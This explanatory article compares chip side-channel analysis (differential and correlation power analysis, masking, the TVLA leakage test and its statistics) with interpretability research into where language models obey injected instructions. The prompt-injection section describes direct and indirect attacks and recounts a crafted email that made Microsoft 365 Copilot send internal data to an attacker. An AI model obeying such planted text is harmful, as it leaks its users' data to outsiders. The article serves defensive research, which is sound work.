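# Hardware side-channel analysis and the search for security-relevant circuits in neural networks

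## Locating a weakness in a chip and in a language model

Side-channel analysis is the study of how computing devices reveal secrets through physical by-products. A chip that encrypts a message draws current, takes time and emits radio waves, and all of these can vary with the data it processes. A by-product that varies this way is called a side channel. Chip evaluators have measured side channels since the late 1990s to learn whether a device reveals a secret, and then to trace the weakness to a moment, a signal or a gate in the circuit.

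Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field than hardware side-channel analysis, examines the internal computations of neural networks. Some of its researchers now work on a security problem in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A model may follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in the text it processes, and the researchers want to know which parts of the network cause this. Both fields study large systems with a known kind of failure and try to locate where the failure arises.

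### Power use and secret keys

Encryption uses a key, a string of bits that only the legitimate parties hold, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one. In AES-128, a widely used cipher, the key is 16 bytes long, so an attacker who guesses blindly has 2¹²⁸ possible keys to try. Cryptographers design such ciphers to withstand any analysis of their inputs and outputs. A side-channel attacker instead observes the chip during the computation, as it combines the key with the message.

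A chip consists of transistors, which are tiny switches, and switching costs energy. Nešković, Ewert and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, give the usual formula for the power that switching consumes:

P = α × C × V² × f

Here V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and C is the capacitance that a gate must charge or discharge when it switches. α measures how much of the circuit is switching, which depends on the data. For example, more transistors may switch when a processor adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00 (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*).

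Evaluators need a leakage model, which is an assumed link between a value inside the chip and the measurement. The two common models count bits. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of its bits that equal 1, and it suits a register (a small store inside the processor) that starts from zero. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one. If a register goes from 00001111 to 11110000, the Hamming weight is 4 before and after, but the Hamming distance is 8, so the two models predict different measurements for the same event. In side-channel analysis, "leakage" means a statistical dependence of the measurements on a secret value. Engineers also use the term "leakage current" for the current a chip draws when nothing switches, which the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) explains.

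A trace is the series of measurements from one run of a chip. Kocher and colleagues sampled a smart card's power draw 100 million times a second during an AES-128 encryption, and the cipher's ten rounds were plainly visible in the plot. They then recorded 4,000 traces from the same card, using one key, which they knew, and a different random plaintext each time. AES combines a byte of plaintext with a byte of the key, then looks up the result in a table called the S-box. In each trace, the researchers picked out the moment when the card produced the first S-box output. The readings at that moment averaged 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 10.66.

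Since they knew the key, they could calculate the table's output for every trace and sort the traces by its last bit. The readings averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. This gap, about half a standard deviation, is too small to identify the bit from a single trace but is clear in averages over thousands of traces. Differential power analysis uses such gaps to test guesses at an unknown key.

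### What chip evaluators want to know

When Kocher (1998) announced the technique, he wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe any smart card on the market was immune. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) traced the weakness to designers' assumption that secrets stay inside closed, reliable computing environments, when real chips leak information about the operations they process. By 2011 researchers had carried out the attacks on hundreds of devices. Evaluation laboratories use the attackers' techniques to certify products (Karayalcin, Krček and Picek, *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*).

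An evaluator wants to know when a device leaks, where, and how badly. Nešković and colleagues test processor designs in simulation before manufacture. To find when and where a design leaks, they ask at which clock cycles it leaks, which signals contribute, and which software instructions cause it. To fix a leak, a hardware designer can change the circuit around a contributing signal, and a programmer can rewrite or reorder the responsible instructions.

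The severity of a leak is harder to determine. The chip company Rambus (2015) describes the evaluator's task as judging whether leaked information could compromise keys or other secrets, and acknowledges that most devices are too complex for a complete model of their leakage. In the simplest evaluation, which needs no model, a laboratory tries to extract the keys, and the device passes if the laboratory fails. A pass depends on the testers' skill and patience, and it doesn't show the designer which part of the device came closest to failing.

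### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Qwen3-4B, a small open model and the main test case in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses 2,560 numbers per token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 36 in this model, and each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP.

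Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head computes how much weight the current token should give to itself and to each earlier token, then brings in a mixture of information from those positions according to the weights. Each layer has many heads, which work side by side. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they receive. If h is the vector at one position, a typical layer performs two additions, leaving aside some rescaling:

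h → h + attention(h and the earlier vectors)

h → h + MLP(h)

The running vector h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

The additions matter to anyone trying to locate a behaviour. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work showing how the MLPs' contributions to the residual stream affect the model's predictions. But a later layer need not use what an earlier one has added. Information from layer 3 may still be present in layer 30 even if no component in between has used it.

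### Prompt injection

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually starts the input with a system prompt, which states the model's task and limits. The user's request comes next. If the model is an agent with access to tools such as a browser or an email account, the input also contains what they return. The model receives all this text as one sequence of tokens, and Wen and colleagues attribute the security problem to the lack of a hard boundary between the developer's instructions and the rest.

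Prompt injection is text that exploits this lack to make a model follow an attacker's instruction. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, ranks it first in its list of threats to language-model applications. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes two types by where the malicious text sits. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and enters the text in the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside retrieved content or tool output, such as a web page or a shared file, and the user may never see it.

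Whether text is an injection depends on what the user asked for. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, use "injection" for text in a tool output that instructs the agent to do something other than what its user requested. A message reminding colleagues to bring a laptop to a meeting is also an instruction, but it is meant for human readers and is not an attack. Ordinary emails and documents are full of such sentences, so a method that can only recognise instructions will raise many false alarms.

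In a documented case from 2025, Kale and Vishwanath recount, a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a company's mail and files, send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything. Models of 2026 resist most attempts but are still exposed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, but that attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

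### Observing a system and intervening in it

In power analysis, the evaluator observes the chip as it runs normally and looks for a statistical link between the power measurements and a secret. Interpretability researchers observe a language model with a small classifier called a probe. They train the probe to detect a property, such as the presence of an injected instruction, from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes.

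Other methods intervene in the system while it runs. In fault injection, an evaluator deliberately causes an error in a chip and studies the result. Kocher and colleagues list faulty computations among the ways a sound cipher can fail in practice. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run, called the donor, and measures how the output changes.

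Observing a component and intervening on it can lead to different conclusions about it, as a toy network shows. Let s equal 1 if a document contains an injected instruction, and let t equal 1 if the document's text looks as if the user signed it. The network computes three internal values from the input: u₁ is a copy of s, u₂ equals 1 only if s and t both equal 1, and u₃ is always 1. The network obeys the instruction when u₂ × u₃ equals 1, so u₁ does not affect the output.

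Suppose all four combinations of s and t are equally common. A researcher first tests how well each value predicts whether an instruction is present. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random case with an instruction ranks above a random case without one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance. The researcher then takes the run in which the network obeys and replaces one value at a time with the corresponding value from a donor run, in which the instruction was present but the network did not obey.

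| Internal value | AUROC for "instruction present" | Effect of patching from the donor | Effect of forcing the value to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (copy of s) | 1.0 | none | none |
| u₂ (s and t) | 0.75 | network stops obeying | network stops obeying |
| u₃ (always 1) | 0.5 | none | network stops obeying |

The value with the perfect probe score, u₁, has no influence on the behaviour, so a researcher who relied on the probe alone would pick u₁ and be wrong about why the network obeys. Kale and Vishwanath warn that in real models too, high probe accuracy need not mean that the model uses the property. Wen and colleagues found that a probe could detect attacks from the first layer onwards, but patching had a substantial effect only much later in the network.

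In the third row, patching u₃ has no effect because the donor supplies the value that was already there. Forcing u₃ to zero stops the network from obeying, but u₃ is not specific to injected instructions, and a large enough disturbance can stop a network from doing almost anything. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has compared it with the effect of other disturbances.

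Both rows have counterparts in chips. A processor may copy a key byte into a register that no later instruction reads. An error in that register leaves the encrypted message unchanged, but writing the copy can show up in the power trace. Conversely, Nešković and colleagues point out that a signal can be influenced by the key and still reveal nothing through its power use, if it holds the same value for every key.

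The unused copy is a serious finding for a chip evaluator, because the attacker wants the secret and does not care whether the chip needed that register. In the study of prompt injection, a component like u₁ might help raise an alarm, but it does not explain why the model obeys the injected instruction. A chip evaluator can therefore answer their main question fairly directly with power analysis, while an interpretability researcher can answer only part of theirs with a probe.

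### Can the methods of chip evaluation carry over?

Chip evaluators have learned over decades how a test can mislead, and they have turned some of those lessons into written procedures for choosing inputs and deciding what size of effect counts as evidence. There is no agreed procedure of this kind for finding the place where an injected instruction takes control of a language model. Could methods from chip evaluation make that search more rigorous?

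Similar experimental designs already appear in both fields, which gives some reason to think they could share a standard. Nešković and colleagues compare pairs of runs that share a plaintext and differ only in the key, so any systematic difference must come from the key. Kale and Vishwanath compare an attacked conversation with the same conversation without the injected text. But similar logic in one step of an experiment falls far short of a shared standard, and a threshold that suits noisy current measurements may not suit activations, which a researcher can read exactly.

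Searches in December 2026 found no published work that applies a side-channel test protocol to prompt injection. Several papers use similar terms but address other problems. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) applies leakage tests to physical measurements of hardware that runs a neural network instead of a cipher, and does not cover injected instructions. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) concerns a secret in the system prompt, such as a four-digit PIN, which slightly shifts the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated requests. An observer who has the model's weights can use the shift to rank candidate secrets. Whisper Leak, an attack whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "side-channel attacks"*, infers the topic of a user's prompt from the size and timing of encrypted network packets. Karayalcin and colleagues come closest to combining the two fields,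 but in the opposite direction. They use mechanistic interpretability to learn how neural networks intended for attacking chips extract the secret.

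## Differential power analysis

Differential power analysis, widely known as an attack, is also a way to search power traces for the moments when a chip's power use depends on a value computed from the secret key. The analyst needs a set of traces and the plaintext or ciphertext for each, but does not need to know when the chip performs each step.

### Testing a guess at part of the key

The method relies on the fact that ciphers process the key in small pieces. Each S-box output in the first round of AES depends on only one byte of plaintext, X, and one byte of the key, K. The chip combines the two by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree:

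I = S[X ⊕ K]

The analyst knows X and the table S, so the only unknown is K, which has 256 possible values. Testing every value for each of the 16 key bytes takes 4,096 tests, far fewer than a brute-force search for the whole key.

To test one guess, the analyst calculates what I would have been in every trace if the guess were right. One bit of I, for instance the last, then sorts the traces into two groups. The analyst averages each group moment by moment and subtracts one average from the other. If Tᵢ[j] is the reading at moment j in trace i, and Dᵢ is the predicted bit for that trace, the difference of means is:

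Δ[j] = (average of Tᵢ[j] where Dᵢ = 1) − (average of Tᵢ[j] where Dᵢ = 0)

If the guess is right, Dᵢ is the bit the chip computed, and Δ has a peak wherever the power draw depends on that bit. With a wrong guess, the prediction matches the real bit only about half the time, so both groups contain about the same mix of zeros and ones and their averages are nearly equal.

In their 1999 paper, Kocher and colleagues applied differential power analysis to DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key. Each of its eight S-boxes takes in six key bits, so there are 64 guesses per S-box. Together the S-boxes give 48 bits of the key, and the analyst finds the other eight by trying every possibility.

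### A worked example

The following chip and all its numbers are invented. The chip combines a 3-bit input x with a 3-bit key by XOR and looks up the result in a table whose entries at positions 0 to 7 are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The key is 5. During the lookup, the chip draws on average 100 units of power if the bit it finds is 0 and 102 if the bit is 1. At all other times it draws 100 units regardless of the data.

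| Input x | Average reading at the lookup | Bit predicted from guess 5 (right) | Bit predicted from guess 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 102 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 102 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 102 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Guess 5 puts all the readings of 102 in one group and all the readings of 100 in the other, so the group averages differ by 2. Guess 3 puts two readings of 102 and two of 100 in each group, so both averages are 101 and the difference is 0.

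Real readings also contain noise. Suppose its standard deviation is 20 units, ten times the effect of the bit. With N traces split evenly, the difference of means has a standard error of 2 × 20/√N, so quadrupling the number of traces halves the standard error.

| Traces | Expected difference, guess 5 | Expected difference, guess 3 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
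| 10,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

After 1,600 traces, the expected peak is two standard errors high. That would be reasonable evidence if the analyst had chosen the moment in advance, but the analyst searches many moments in the trace. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the largest difference among 1,000 moments at which nothing relevant happens is typically about 3.3 standard errors. The expected peak becomes convincing only at around 10,000 traces, when it reaches five standard errors.

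The smart card described earlier gave a much stronger signal. After 4,000 traces, the gap between its two averages was about 15 times its standard error. When Kocher and colleagues tried all 256 guesses for the first key byte, the correct value, 103, produced large spikes, while wrong guesses produced much smaller ones or a nearly flat line. The first spike appeared when the card computed the S-box output, and others followed as it processed the bit further in the same round. By the second round, the cipher had mixed the bit with so many others that the spikes disappeared.

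### Leakage models and correlation

Sorting by one bit wastes information. An 8-bit processor handles the other seven bits of a byte at the same time, and their contribution to the power draw acts as noise. In 2004 Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, proposed predicting the whole word instead. They assumed that the power W rises in a straight line with the number of bits that flip:

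W = a × H(D ⊕ R) + b

D is the value the chip handles, and R, the reference state, is the value previously on the same wires or in the same register. H(D ⊕ R) is the Hamming distance between the two. The constant a is the power each flipped bit adds, and b covers everything else, including noise. If R is zero, the formula reduces to the Hamming-weight model.

For each guess at the key, the analyst works out the predicted number of flips in every trace, and then calculates how closely these predictions follow the readings at each moment. The measure is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

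ρ = cov(W, H) / (σ_W × σ_H)

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and each σ is a standard deviation. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. For random data in a word of n bits, with noise of standard deviation σ_b, the model implies:

ρ = a√n / √(na² + 4σ_b²)

A model that covers only l of the n bits gives √(l/n) times the full correlation, so predicting one bit out of eight gives about 35% of it. Since the number of traces needed to detect a weak correlation grows roughly as 1/ρ², the one-bit method needs about eight times as many. Errors in the reference state also reduce the correlation, by a quarter if one of its eight bits is wrong.

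Brier and colleagues tested the method on DES. On an 8-bit chip, 40 traces were enough to pick out the right guess for all eight S-boxes. The right guess for the first S-box had a correlation of 92% and the best wrong guess 74%, and the margin was at least 12 percentage points on every S-box. On a 32-bit chip, with 100 traces, the right guess again had the highest correlation every time. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew how the chips stored their tables and what the reference state was.

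The choice of statistic matters less than the leakage model. *One for all* (Mangard, Oswald and Standaert, 2011) showed that difference of means, correlation and Bayesian attacks are essentially equivalent at a single point in the trace if they start from the same model. Correlation analysis has an advantage because it lets the analyst use a better description of the chip.

Correlation analysis can miss a leak if its model of the power draw is poor. Kocher and colleagues found the bit-counting models reasonable for software on some 8-bit microcontrollers but less so for larger chips, where different bits can leak by different amounts. On one programmable chip running AES, the power draw fell well below average when the chip wrote a zero byte into a register, and fell further when the new byte was identical to the old one. A plain bit count would not single out those cases. When correlation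 analysis finds nothing, the analyst therefore cannot tell from that result whether the chip leaks little or the model is wrong.

### Ghost peaks

In practice, some wrong guesses produce peaks instead of a flat line. Analysts call these ghost peaks. On the invented chip, guess 4 produces one because the bit it predicts is the opposite of the real bit for every input. The two correct groups are therefore swapped, and the difference is −2. The minus sign isn't enough to rule the guess out, because a 1 may draw more or less power than a 0, depending on the circuit. On the smart card above, a 1 drew less.

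Ghost peaks arise because the predictions from two key guesses come from the same table and can resemble each other. Suppose the predicted bit is 0 and 1 equally often, and a wrong guess predicts it correctly in a fraction p of cases. If only this bit affects the power draw, the wrong guess gives a peak 2p − 1 times as high as the true one. At p = ½ there is no peak, which is the textbook case. For one output bit of the fifth S-box in DES, Brier and colleagues give a pair of keys whose predictions agree on 56 of the 64 inputs, so the ghost peak is three quarters as high as the real one. Kocher and colleagues give an example on the second S-box in which the wrong guess predicts the bit incorrectly on 60 of the 64 inputs, producing an inverted peak seven eighths as high.

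Collecting more traces removes noise but not these ghost peaks, which reflect a real relation between the wrong prediction and what the chip computes. Brier and colleagues checked this with 200 traces from an unprotected 8-bit chip. The measured peaks, including the ghost peaks, closely matched those simulated from their leakage model, and using many more traces would not have changed the ranking of the guesses. They also found that the true peak can be smaller than some ghost peaks, or vanish. This happens because the one-bit method assumes that the neighbouring bits in the word are independent of the target bit, but the S-box and the way the program stores it make them dependent.

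### Wrong guesses as controls

Despite the ghost peaks, the wrong guesses are among the method's main strengths because each one serves as a control experiment. The traces, the noise and the number of moments searched stay the same, and only the assignment of traces to groups changes. The 255 wrong guesses for an AES key byte therefore show the analyst how large a peak can get without the correct key. If interference makes one region of the traces unusually noisy, spurious spikes can appear there for any guess, so the analyst will not mistake them for evidence in favour of one.

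A random split of the traces would show how large a peak noise alone can produce. Comparison with the wrong key guesses is a stricter test, because some of them are nearly right and share much of the correct guess's structure. The margin between the best guess and the runner-up is therefore more informative than the height of the peak.

Because the cipher's tables are public, the analyst can also predict which ghost peaks should appear if a given candidate key is correct. Kocher and colleagues call ghost peaks "harmonics" for this reason and use their pattern to confirm a guess. In DES, the pattern differs between the output bits of an S-box, so a wrong guess that produces a large peak for one bit will usually produce a smaller one for another.

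These controls depend on a good choice of target. If the analyst predicted a bit of X ⊕ K, before the S-box, half of all key guesses would always give the right bit and the other half would always give its opposite, so no number of traces could separate the guesses within either half. The S-box scrambles its input enough that most wrong guesses give different predictions from the right one.

An attacker has to judge whether each part of the key has been recovered correctly, because one wrong byte makes the whole key wrong. Thillard, Prouff and Roche, in *Success through confidence*, treat the ability to make this judgement as central to the attack's efficiency. A pass/fail leakage test that compares two sets of inputs without guessing a key has no wrong guesses to judge its result against, so it needs another standard of evidence.

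### Masking

Designers can defeat the basic method by never letting the chip handle the predicted bit itself. In masking, the chip draws a fresh random bit r and represents the secret-dependent bit b by two shares, r and b ⊕ r. XORing the shares recovers b, but a masked cipher doesn't combine them until the final output. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever b is.

In the next invented example, the chip handles r first and b ⊕ r later. Each time, it draws 9 units for a 0 and 11 for a 1.

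| b | r | b ⊕ r | Reading at first moment | Reading at second moment | Product of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 121 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 99 |

At each of the two moments, the reading is 9 or 11 equally often, whether b is 0 or 1. The difference of means at either moment is therefore zero, even with the right key guess and unlimited traces. But the two readings match when b is 0 and differ when b is 1, so their product averages 101 for b = 0 and 99 for b = 1. Waddle and Wagner give the general result in *Towards Efficient Second-Order Power Analysis*. If the average reading is m and each share shifts it up or down by δ, the product averages m² + δ² for b = 0 and m² − δ² for b = 1.

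An analysis that combines two points of the trace in this way is called second-order, and one that combines more points is called higher-order. In *Using Second-Order Power Analysis to Attack DPA Resistant Software*, Messerges (2000) modified a vulnerable routine to resist the ordinary method, then showed that a second-order attack could break the new version. Masking still makes the attack much harder, because multiplying two readings also multiplies their noise. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 10, the analyst needs about 100 times as many traces as for the same bit without a mask, even after subtracting the average from each reading before multiplying. In noisy conditions, the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of shares.

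The analyst must also find the right pair of moments. A trace with 1,000 points contains 499,500 pairs, and Waddle and Wagner considered searching them all extremely taxing. Their shortcut uses a Fourier transform to look for any fixed interval at which a trace correlates with itself. This takes less computing time but requires more traces.

Masking also gives less protection if the chip handles both shares at once. In the example, the combined reading would be 18 or 22 when b is 0 and always 20 when b is 1. The average is 20 either way, so the difference of means still shows no peak, but the spread depends on the secret. Squaring each reading's distance from the average before comparing the means makes the peak reappear. The claim that no single point depends on the secret therefore holds only if the chip handles the shares at different times, as well as keeping them separate in the program.

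### From a moment to a cause

When the right guess produces a clearly larger peak than the wrong ones, the peak shows that the power draw at that moment depends on the predicted value, or on something correlated with it. It also shows when this happens, so the analyst doesn't need to know the time beforehand. Kocher and colleagues write that the method "automatically locates correlated regions in a device's power consumption". They also used it to reverse-engineer unknown algorithms by proposing a value that the device might compute and checking for a peak.

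Brier and colleagues saw peaks for the right guess at moments when the chip was not explicitly handling the target bit, because other data in the algorithm partly correlated with it. In a simpler experiment, they ran a short program 256 times that loaded a byte from memory, changing the byte's value each time. Loading the byte once produced two successive peaks in the correlation between its value and the power draw, the first when the byte replaced its own address on the chip's internal wiring and the second when the code of the next instruction replaced the byte.

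A peak also does not show which gate caused it. A power reading is the total power drawn by all the chip's circuits at that instant, and many of them may be switching in response to the same bit. In the first invented chip, one gate that draws 2 extra units when the bit is 1 would produce the same traces as two gates that draw 1 extra unit each. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to see individual signals inside the circuit, which a simulation of the design can provide.

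## The standard leakage test and its critics

An attacker uses differential power analysis to recover a key, but a certification laboratory can load a key of its own choosing and wants to know whether the device leaks. In 2011 Goodwill, Jun and colleagues proposed a test for this purpose, now known as Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*. The laboratory runs the device on prescribed inputs, sorts the traces into two groups and checks whether the groups differ by more than noise would explain, so a device can fail without anyone recovering a key.

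### Fixed against random inputs

In the best-known version of the test, the tester encrypts one chosen plaintext many times and, under the same key, a large number of random plaintexts. If the power draw doesn't depend on the data, the two groups of traces have the same expected reading at every moment. For each moment, the tester calculates the Welch t-statistic:

t = (X_A − X_B) / √(S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

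X_A and X_B are the average readings in groups A and B, S_A and S_B are the standard deviations, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of traces. The numerator is the difference of means from differential power analysis and the denominator is its standard error, so t is the difference measured in standard errors. Goodwill and colleagues set the limit at 4.5 in either direction. If a device has no leak and the sample is large, noise alone pushes t past that limit at a given moment with a probability of about 7 in a million.

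Evaluators call this a non-specific test because it doesn't target a particular value inside the chip. Any value that depends on the input can cause the difference, so the test is sensitive, but the tester learns little about the cause. A specific test sorts the random-input traces by one named value, such as a bit of an S-box output, which the tester calculates from the known key. It amounts to differential power analysis with only the correct key guess. Goodwill and colleagues list 896 specific tests for a single round of AES, and the tester chooses the round without telling the vendor.

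The test can miss a leak if the fixed input is poorly chosen. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019) gives an example in which the power draw follows a byte's Hamming weight, the number of its bits set to 1. A random byte has an average weight of four. If the fixed plaintext makes this byte equal 15, or 00001111 in binary, its weight is also four, so the averages match even though the byte leaks. The plaintext that Goodwill and colleagues prescribe produces several zero bytes in the middle of the encryption, each four bits below the average. Goodwill and colleagues also judge this test only on the middle third of the encryption, because at the start and end the chip handles the plaintext and the ciphertext, which differ between the groups without revealing any secret.

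They tried the method on three devices running AES. The table gives the highest t-statistic, ignoring its sign, in each type of test.

| Test | Smart card, unprotected | Programmable chip, unprotected | Programmable chip, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed against random | 74.9 | 190 | not run |
| Bits of round input ⊕ round output | 4.17 | 5.24 | 3.72 |
| Bits of S-box output | 26.9 | 4.23 | 3.47 |
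| Bits of round output | 57.1 | 3.68 | 3.38 |
| Byte values of round output | 62.7 | 5.54 | 3.94 |

The two unprotected devices failed different bit tests. The smart card leaked the values it computed, as the Hamming-weight model predicts, while the programmable chip leaked the change from one round's value to the next, as the Hamming-distance model predicts. A laboratory that tested only the S-box bits would have passed the programmable chip, even though it had no protection. Both devices failed the fixed-against-random test by a wide margin. The masked chip passed every test run on it, but these were only the less sensitive specific tests, because the chip did not allow repeated encryption of the same data under one key.

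### Two safeguards against false alarms

A trace contains thousands of readings, so noise alone may push t past the limit at one of them. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require two independent data sets. The device fails only if t passes ±4.5 at the same moment and with the same sign in both sets. A real leak should recur in this way, but a chance crossing rarely does.

Slow temperature changes are a different problem, because they shift the readings of the chip and the measuring equipment over the hours of a test. Suppose a laboratory records all its fixed-input traces in the morning and all its random-input traces in the afternoon. With 5,000 traces in each group and noise of 20 units, the standard error is 0.4, so a drift of 1.8 units is enough to raise t to 4.5. A second data set collected in the same order would not help, because the drift would separate the groups in the same direction.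 Goodwill and colleagues therefore recommend interleaving the fixed and random encryptions, so that both groups sample the same conditions.

### The arithmetic of many tests

If a single test gives a false alarm with probability a, then m independent tests give at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − a)^m

Whitnall and Oswald take the 4.5 limit to imply a false-alarm probability of a ≈ 0.00001 for each reading, and compare it with the 0.05 customary in many sciences. At a = 0.05, the chance that a leak-free trace with 1,000 independent readings produces no false alarm is about 5 in 10²³. If a device fails only when the same reading crosses the limit with the same sign in two data sets, the probability for each reading falls from a to a²/2, because the signs of two false alarms agree only half the time.

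| Condition for failing | a = 0.05 | a = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 1,000 readings crosses the limit in one data set | practically 100% | 1.0% |
| The same reading crosses in both data sets, in the same direction | 71% | 0.000005% |

Neighbouring readings in a real trace are not independent, which lowers these false-alarm rates. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured the effect on recordings of electromagnetic emissions from a chip running ML-KEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They assigned the traces to two groups at random, so every alarm was false. They applied the 4.5 limit once, after 4,096 traces, to all 13,000 to 20,000 readings and got false alarms in 0.0–4.7% of trials. If the readings were independent, the formula would give roughly 8 to 13%.

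Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also applied the limit after every 1,000 traces, as an evaluator might when deciding whether to continue, and the rate rose to 2.7–12.9%. Evaluators do stop early in practice. For example, Goodwill and colleagues stopped collecting data from their smart card after four minutes because it had already failed. The figures from Feretzakis and Papaspyridis come from one device, with a single data set per trial. A confirming data set would remove most such alarms.

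Their remedy is a statistic that evaluators can inspect as often as they like without raising the false-alarm rate above a chosen level. When there is no leakage, it behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which are unlikely ever to grow large. In their main comparison on recordings with added noise, it needed 1.7 to 2.4 times as many traces as a test with its sample size fixed in advance. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also recommend randomly assigning traces as a routine check on any leakage test. This provides a control, like the wrong key guesses in differential power analysis, and requires no new measurements.

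### The 2016 standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted a version of TVLA in 2016 as ISO/IEC 17825. The standard covered the upper two of four security levels for cryptographic devices. For ciphers such as AES, in which both parties share one key, it required only this test against differential attacks. ISO/IEC (2016) described the approach as "push-button", technically sound, repeatable and moderate in cost.

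The standard allowed a false-alarm probability of 0.05 at each reading, which puts the limit on t at about 1.96 instead of 4.5. It kept the confirming data set, but this helps little at 0.05, as the table above shows. Whitnall and Oswald calculate that a leak-free device is more likely than not to fail once its traces reach 600 independent readings. They conclude that a laboratory following the standard exactly would fail almost every device.

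They recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a 5% overall rate across 1,000 readings, the significance level for each reading is 0.00005, which corresponds to a limit of about 4.06. The limit of 4.5 would give the same overall rate for about 7,400 readings. The correction can replace the second data set, so the laboratory can use all its traces in one stronger test. In their simulations with the stricter 0.00001 level, the corrected test found more of the real leaks than the repeated one. Some statisticians prefer to control the proportion of findings that are false. This looser requirement suits certification poorly because one false finding is enough to fail a device.

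### How many traces a leak requires

A stricter limit makes it easier to miss a real leak. The probability that a test detects a leak of a given size is its statistical power, and the probability of a miss, b, is 1 minus the power. Whitnall and Oswald measure the size of a leak by Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the readings. For two groups of equal size and similar noise, the total number of traces required is:

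N = 4(z_{a/2} + z_b)² / d²

Here z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If a and b are both 0.05, then z_{a/2} is 1.96 and z_b is 1.645, which makes the numerator about 52. Detecting the leak in the opening section's unprotected smart card, whose averages were almost half a standard deviation apart, would take about 240 traces. Detecting a leak with d = 0.04 takes about 32,500, and one with d = 0.001 takes 52 million. Lowering a to 0.00001 while keeping b at 0.05 raises the number of traces for d = 0.04 to about 92,000.

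The 2016 standard instead fixed the number of traces at 10,000 for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Whether this is enough depends on what size of leak matters, and using the test's own results to decide that would be circular. Whitnall and Oswald used successful attacks as their criterion. They attacked AES on three devices and measured d at the moments when the attack reliably found the right part of the key. The smallest value on any device was 0.041, so they took 0.04 as realistic. They also considered 0.001, because other researchers had broken masked hardware using up to 500 million traces.

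They then calculated the miss rates for a trace of 1,400 readings, 30 of which leak, using a = 0.05 and the confirming data set.

| Size of leak (d) | Traces | Chance of missing a given leak | Chance of missing all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10,000 | 91.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.04 | 100,000 | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 96.9% |

The test at level 4 is adequate for leaks of 0.04. At level 3 it would still find at least one of the 30 leaks in most cases, but a "fail" would be weak evidence of a leak. If the readings are independent, a device with no leaks and a trace of the same length fails 83% of the time, compared with about 99% for the device with 30 leaks of 0.04. The test doesn't come close to detecting the smallest leaks at either level.

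Whitnall and Oswald consider a single leak among 1,000 readings typical of protected hardware. In that case, a reliable test with the Bonferroni correction needs about 81,000 traces to detect an effect size of d = 0.04 and 130 million for d = 0.001. They warn against using these numbers to measure how long a device would resist an attacker, because an attack that targets one weakness with a good model of how it leaks can succeed with far fewer traces than a general search for leaks.

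### What a pass leaves open

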